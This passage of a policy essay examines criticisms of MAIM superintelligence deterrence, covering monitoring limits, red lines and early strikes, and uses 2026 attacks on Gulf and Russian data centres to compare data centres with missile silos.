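That gap is the main objection in Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). He argues that chips, compute and data centres are poor guides to progress towards superintelligence, because a new algorithm may matter more. American intelligence could see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a rush to superintelligence. It could also miss a powerful new design. Senior officials in the Biden and Trump administrations said DeepSeek's R1 had surprised them.

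Arnold has other worries about monitoring. Progress may come in bursts too fast for spies to follow. Several companies, each with many sites, are working at once. A state that wants to avoid sabotage has a reason to spread false reports that it is behind. A spy close enough to judge a rival's progress could also steal its methods, so the rival may treat monitoring as an attempt to overtake it.

False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5 of every 100 very large AI projects are bids for dominance, and that intelligence agencies flag 90 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the harmless ones. They will then raise about 14 alarms, of which 9 or 10 are false. Better pictures of the buildings would hardly help, since harmless and dangerous projects use the same kind of building.

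Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied to the critics in September 2025 in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence and that MAIM at least proposes remedies, including talks and inspections.

Abandoning MAIM would not make AI easier to observe. But for deterrence to work, a state must believe both that the threat is credible and that its rival will leave it alone if it holds back. If false alarms are common, holding back does little to keep it safe. The case for MAIM therefore depends on evidence about what happens inside data centres. Satellites can't provide that evidence, though inspectors might be able to.

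### Red lines and early strikes

Critics also say that MAIM has no clear red line, meaning a step that would trigger sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the red line is what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own and each generation designs the next. They distinguish this from research in which AI only helps people.

David Abecassis objected that recursive AI improvement might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it would take months to years by most projections, and that if the line for intervening proved too late, better monitoring would let states agree on an earlier one.

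They also deny that red lines have to be precise. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. The generals have never said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold. The analogy is imperfect because it could be harder to tell when an AI red line has been crossed. A government that shuts down another country's power grid knows it has done so, and its victim notices the blackout. The move from AI-assisted to fully autonomous research could be gradual and would happen inside a company's software. The developer might not agree that it had crossed the line, and the rival might learn of it late or wrongly believe it had happened.

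Arnold fears that this uncertainty could lead to an early strike. Each side may reason that the other will attack if it thinks superintelligence is close, and so decide to attack first. Vulnerable bombers and missiles prompted the same reasoning in the 1950s, but it applies less well here. Destroying a rival's data centre does not stop the rival from sabotaging yours, unless the rival was using that data centre to run its cyberattacks. Striking first therefore gains much less than it did when a surprise attack could destroy the other side's means of reply.

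The stronger motive for acting early is preventive, because a project that is vulnerable now may be beyond reach once it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves think a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

American analysts have begun to discuss such attacks openly. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, September 2026) reported on a paper by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The paper raised the possibility of striking Chinese data centres to stop China from reaching artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean AI that matches people at most mental work. According to Developpez.com's *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, Stokes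 called this the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, so the headlines made him sound more supportive of strikes than he was.

Sina's *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026) reported that he also wanted the Pentagon and the National Security Agency to work out what intelligence such a strike would require. It called his paper inflammatory, and its headline quoted a Chinese AI expert who attributed the "reckless talk" to American anxiety. One news item doesn't show what Chinese leaders think, but it illustrates a difficulty for MAIM. Its supporters see the threat of sabotage as self-defence, but the threatened country may see it as a plan for aggression. RAND's Iskander Rehman and his co-authors had already called such threats "unilateral and coercive".

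### Whether sabotage would stop a determined state

Rehman and his co-authors also doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter a state from pursuing its project. The state would lose the project by giving it up, just as it would if a rival sabotaged it, so it might as well try.

The arithmetic depends on how much worse sabotage is than stopping voluntarily. Let *G* be what a state would gain from success, *L* the extra loss if a rival wrecks the project, and *x* the chance that the rival manages it. Counting only these, the state will go ahead if

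(1 − *x*)*G* > *xL*

which means that *x* has to be at least *G*/(*G* + *L*) to deter it. If *G* is 100 and *L* is 25, sabotage must have an 80 per cent chance of success. If *L* is zero, as the RAND objection roughly assumes, nothing short of certainty will do. Publishing a data centre's location can raise *x* a little. It does nothing to *L*, which depends on what else the owner would lose, such as income from customers or the trust of investors.

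Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state that won't stop. Its rivals can begin with mild sabotage to show that they are serious. They can push the state towards safer methods by aiming their threats at the riskiest ones, above all recursion. The state will have to spend money on protection instead of research. And if it fortifies its sites and refuses to negotiate, everyone else will know what it intends. This is a more modest claim than the original, since MAIM would lead to a slower and more expensive race instead of a standoff.

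Other critics, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, argue that MAIM lacks features that made MAD work, such as reliable retaliation and certainty about who attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM needs neither, because states would disable a dangerous project before it succeeded rather than retaliate after an attack. They compare this with American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons.

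The Iranian example hardly suggests stability. Sabotage and bombing set Iran's programme back, but they also drove it further into hiding and did not prevent the 2026 war.

### Iran's attacks on Amazon

During that war, in early March 2026, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. All three belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. AWS reported structural damage, interrupted power and water damage from firefighting, and warned that recovery would be "prolonged", according to Forever Wars' *When The War Goes AI, The Data Centers Will Be Targets*.

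The full extent of the damage took six months to emerge. In September, AWS announced that it could not restore anything customers had kept only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE "availability zones", groups of data centres kept separate so that one failure won't take down the others. Most customers had resumed work in other regions using backups or copies, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). AWS was still replacing the equipment and promised an update "in the coming months".

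The damage in Bahrain affected several zones and exceeded what AWS had designed its services to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). Some of it may date from July, when Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main centre there with cruise missiles (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026). Iran's state broadcaster described the attack as a reply to American strikes on construction sites and civilian areas (Карташов, *Иран нанес удар по дата-центру Amazon в Бахрейне*, 2026). Amazon's September announcement traced the disruption to March and did not settle whether Iran's claim was true.

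Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military. Researchers at Just Security, a legal website, doubted that the sites held American military data. US rules normally require cloud companies to keep such data inside the United States or on American bases, and the researchers knew of no exemption, according to Cobb County Courier's *Why Iran targeted Amazon data centers*. But Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argues that Washington had put Gulf data centres to military use.

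Economic pressure explains the choice of target at least as well. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, an analysis by the British defence institute RUSI, notes that the attacks damaged the Gulf states' reputation as a safe place to invest. Hitting an American technology company also let Iran threaten the US stock market. In Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026), Elisa Ewers of the Council on Foreign Relations similarly interpreted the attacks as a warning to Iran's neighbours and Washington that direct conflict with Iran would be expensive.

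Iran attacked ordinary cloud services that banks and shops relied on. It wasn't trying to stop Amazon from building superintelligence, so the attacks weren't the kind of sabotage that MAIM describes. They do confirm one of the theory's premises, that data centres are hard to defend, and suggest that the attacker need not be a superpower with hypersonic missiles.

### The threat to Stargate and the UAE's new plans

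A month later, in April 2026, Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE, a site built specifically for AI, as a potential target. The video included a map of its supposed location and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight". Stargate UAE is a $30 billion, 1 GW cluster and the first phase of a campus in Abu Dhabi that the UAE and its American partners announced in 2025. The campus has a planned capacity of 5 GW, making it one of the largest outside the United States, and the companies involved include OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia.

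By September the UAE was quietly changing its plan for a single data-centre campus of 26 square kilometres, six people told Reuters (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). Four of them said the project would now probably become a network of data centres spread around the country. Officials were considering air defences, putting some buildings underground and placing the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. The first phase would mostly go ahead as planned, with extra protection against air attack.

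G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said that work was progressing as planned and the details were under continuous review. Reuters could not establish how close the new plan was to approval or what it would cost. In May, Mohammed Soliman had argued in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans* (2026) that the Iranian attacks were meant to create hesitation about the UAE's AI plans and had failed. The September report partly supports him, because the UAE was redesigning the project rather than abandoning it.

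The UAE is considering fortifying data centres, which is almost exactly what Hendrycks and colleagues wanted states to renounce. It has an innocent reason, since Iranian drones had already hit two data centres on its territory. This undermines an argument for MAIM that treats fortification as evidence of a bid for dominance. After 2026, any government can say that it is burying a data centre to protect it from drones, and that may well be true.

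### Whether publication mattered

Published information probably made little difference to Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres. Amazon had openly launched its Bahrain cloud region in 2019 and its UAE region in 2022, so Iran had years to find the buildings. Iran also had its own satellite images and perhaps Russia's. No public evidence shows how it chose which buildings to attack.

In Stargate's case, only part of the information was public. The partners had announced the project's existence, size and host country, but its exact location was not publicly known, according to The Straits Times. Two people familiar with the matter confirmed to Reuters that the map in the video was right. Iran had therefore found the site without an official announcement of its location, possibly using satellites, informants or work by outside analysts.

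Such a site is hard to hide. In the EU's free satellite images, where each pixel covers 10 metres by 10 metres, the planned campus would fill about 260,000 pixels. The first phase accounts for a fifth of the power, and if it also took up a fifth of the land, it would fill about 52,000 pixels. Keeping the address secret might delay a rival's analysts, but would be unlikely to stop them from finding the site.

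The video was a unilateral exposure. It was useful to Iran even without a missile strike, because it showed investors and customers that Iran could find the site. The confirmation months later may also have helped Iran, since an attacker benefits from knowing that it has identified a site correctly.

The attacks were probably a stronger reason for the redesign than the map was. Reuters' sources said Emirati officials began their review soon after Iran started firing on Gulf countries, which was before the video appeared. Bombing also did more than exposure to encourage Iran to hide its own nuclear programme.

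### From the Gulf to the United States and China

Iran's attacks provide little direct evidence of whether China would strike an American data centre, or the United States a Chinese one. Iran was already being bombed, so it had less to lose by widening the war. It hit facilities in the UAE and Bahrain, which host American forces but have no nuclear weapons. If China or the United States attacked data centres on the other's soil, it could start a war between two nuclear powers, a far greater risk than Iran took by hitting the Gulf.

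The war between Russia and Ukraine is a closer comparison in one respect. In early October 2026 Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, in retaliation for Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centres. Russians had trouble sending email, making payments and finding their way around cities. Connor Martin describes the attacks in *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations. Days later Ukraine hit a data centre that Russia's biggest bank was building.

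Russia's nuclear weapons did not deter Ukraine from attacking Russian data centres, and the prospect of retaliation had not deterred Russia from attacking Ukraine's. But the two countries had been at war for more than four years, and Ukraine had already bombed Russia's nuclear-capable aircraft. These attacks are evidence about what states do during a war, whereas MAIM is mainly about restraint in peacetime.

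The historian Phillips O'Brien predicts in *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War* (2026) that states will treat data centres as legitimate targets from now on, and will attack them even in conflicts short of war. If he is right, each attack will make the threat behind MAIM easier to believe, but will also make it harder to limit attacks to dangerous AI projects, because a government whose data centre has been hit may not know whether the attacker wanted to stop its research or hurt its economy.

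American companies' data centres abroad might be the most likely place for the superpowers to test each other. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that such sites may attract adversaries who want to harm a rival. China could damage American compute in a third country without attacking American soil, and Washington might find it harder to justify a full military response. Iran's attacks on Gulf data centres in March offer only mild encouragement for this approach, because they did not stop the United States from resuming its bombing in July, although nobody can know what Washington would have done without them.

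### A data centre compared with a missile silo

Both kinds of site are fixed, expensive and visible from space, so exposing either kind gives an attacker much the same information, but losing one kind has very different consequences from losing the other.

| | Missile silo | AI data centre |
|---|---|---|
| **What an attack destroys** | A missile and its warheads | Chips, any work in progress and data stored nowhere else |
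| **What the owner still has** | Its other missiles, submarines and bombers | Copies of models and data, its researchers and its other data centres |
| **Time to replace** | Probably years | Months to years, depending on the supply of chips |
| **Effect on the power to retaliate** | Small for one silo, severe if the enemy destroys most of the force | Usually none |
| **Pressure to use it before losing it** | High in a crisis if the force is vulnerable | Low, though an owner might rush to finish or copy a model |

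The damage from an attack on a data centre depends on its timing. An attack during a training run may destroy months of work, unless the developer has been saving copies elsewhere. Once the run is complete, the model is a file that can be stored elsewhere. DeepSeek's models with 1.6 trillion parameters, for example, would take up about 1.6 terabytes at one byte per parameter, which fits on a portable drive. An owner with such a copy would still have the model after an attack, but would need many chips to run it for millions of users.

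Exposing both sides' data centres equally would not threaten them equally, because how quickly an owner could recover depends on its access to chips. Amazon can buy from Nvidia and plans to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on infrastructure, yet it had not replaced its damaged Gulf sites after six months. Russia will find it much harder to replace the Nvidia chips that Yandex's supercomputers used, because sales to Russia are restricted. China is somewhere in between. Horinger alone holds a noticeable share of Huawei's 910C chips, so losing it would hurt China more than losing a site of the same size would hurt the United States.

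An owner that rebuilt a destroyed site quickly could still fall behind in an AI race. If rebuilding the site to its old size took two years, the world's largest site would by then have grown about elevenfold at the recent pace.

Data centres differ from missile silos most in how their loss affects retaliation. A country that loses most of its silos may be unable to strike back, but one that loses its largest data centre still has its army and, if it is a nuclear power, its missiles. Exposing data centres therefore does less damage to crisis stability than exposing missiles. But the risk of nuclear retaliation also makes a threat to bomb a nuclear power's data centre hard to believe. Covert sabotage is a more credible threat, though it depends more on access to the computers than on overhead photographs of the site.

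This would change if armed forces came to depend on a few large data centres to detect attacks, direct weapons or defend their networks. Destroying those sites might leave their owner unable to detect attacks or use its weapons, and publishing their locations would carry some of the danger of publishing where missile trucks park. The UAE's idea of putting military data inside mountains suggests that at least one government already considers some data centres too important to lose.
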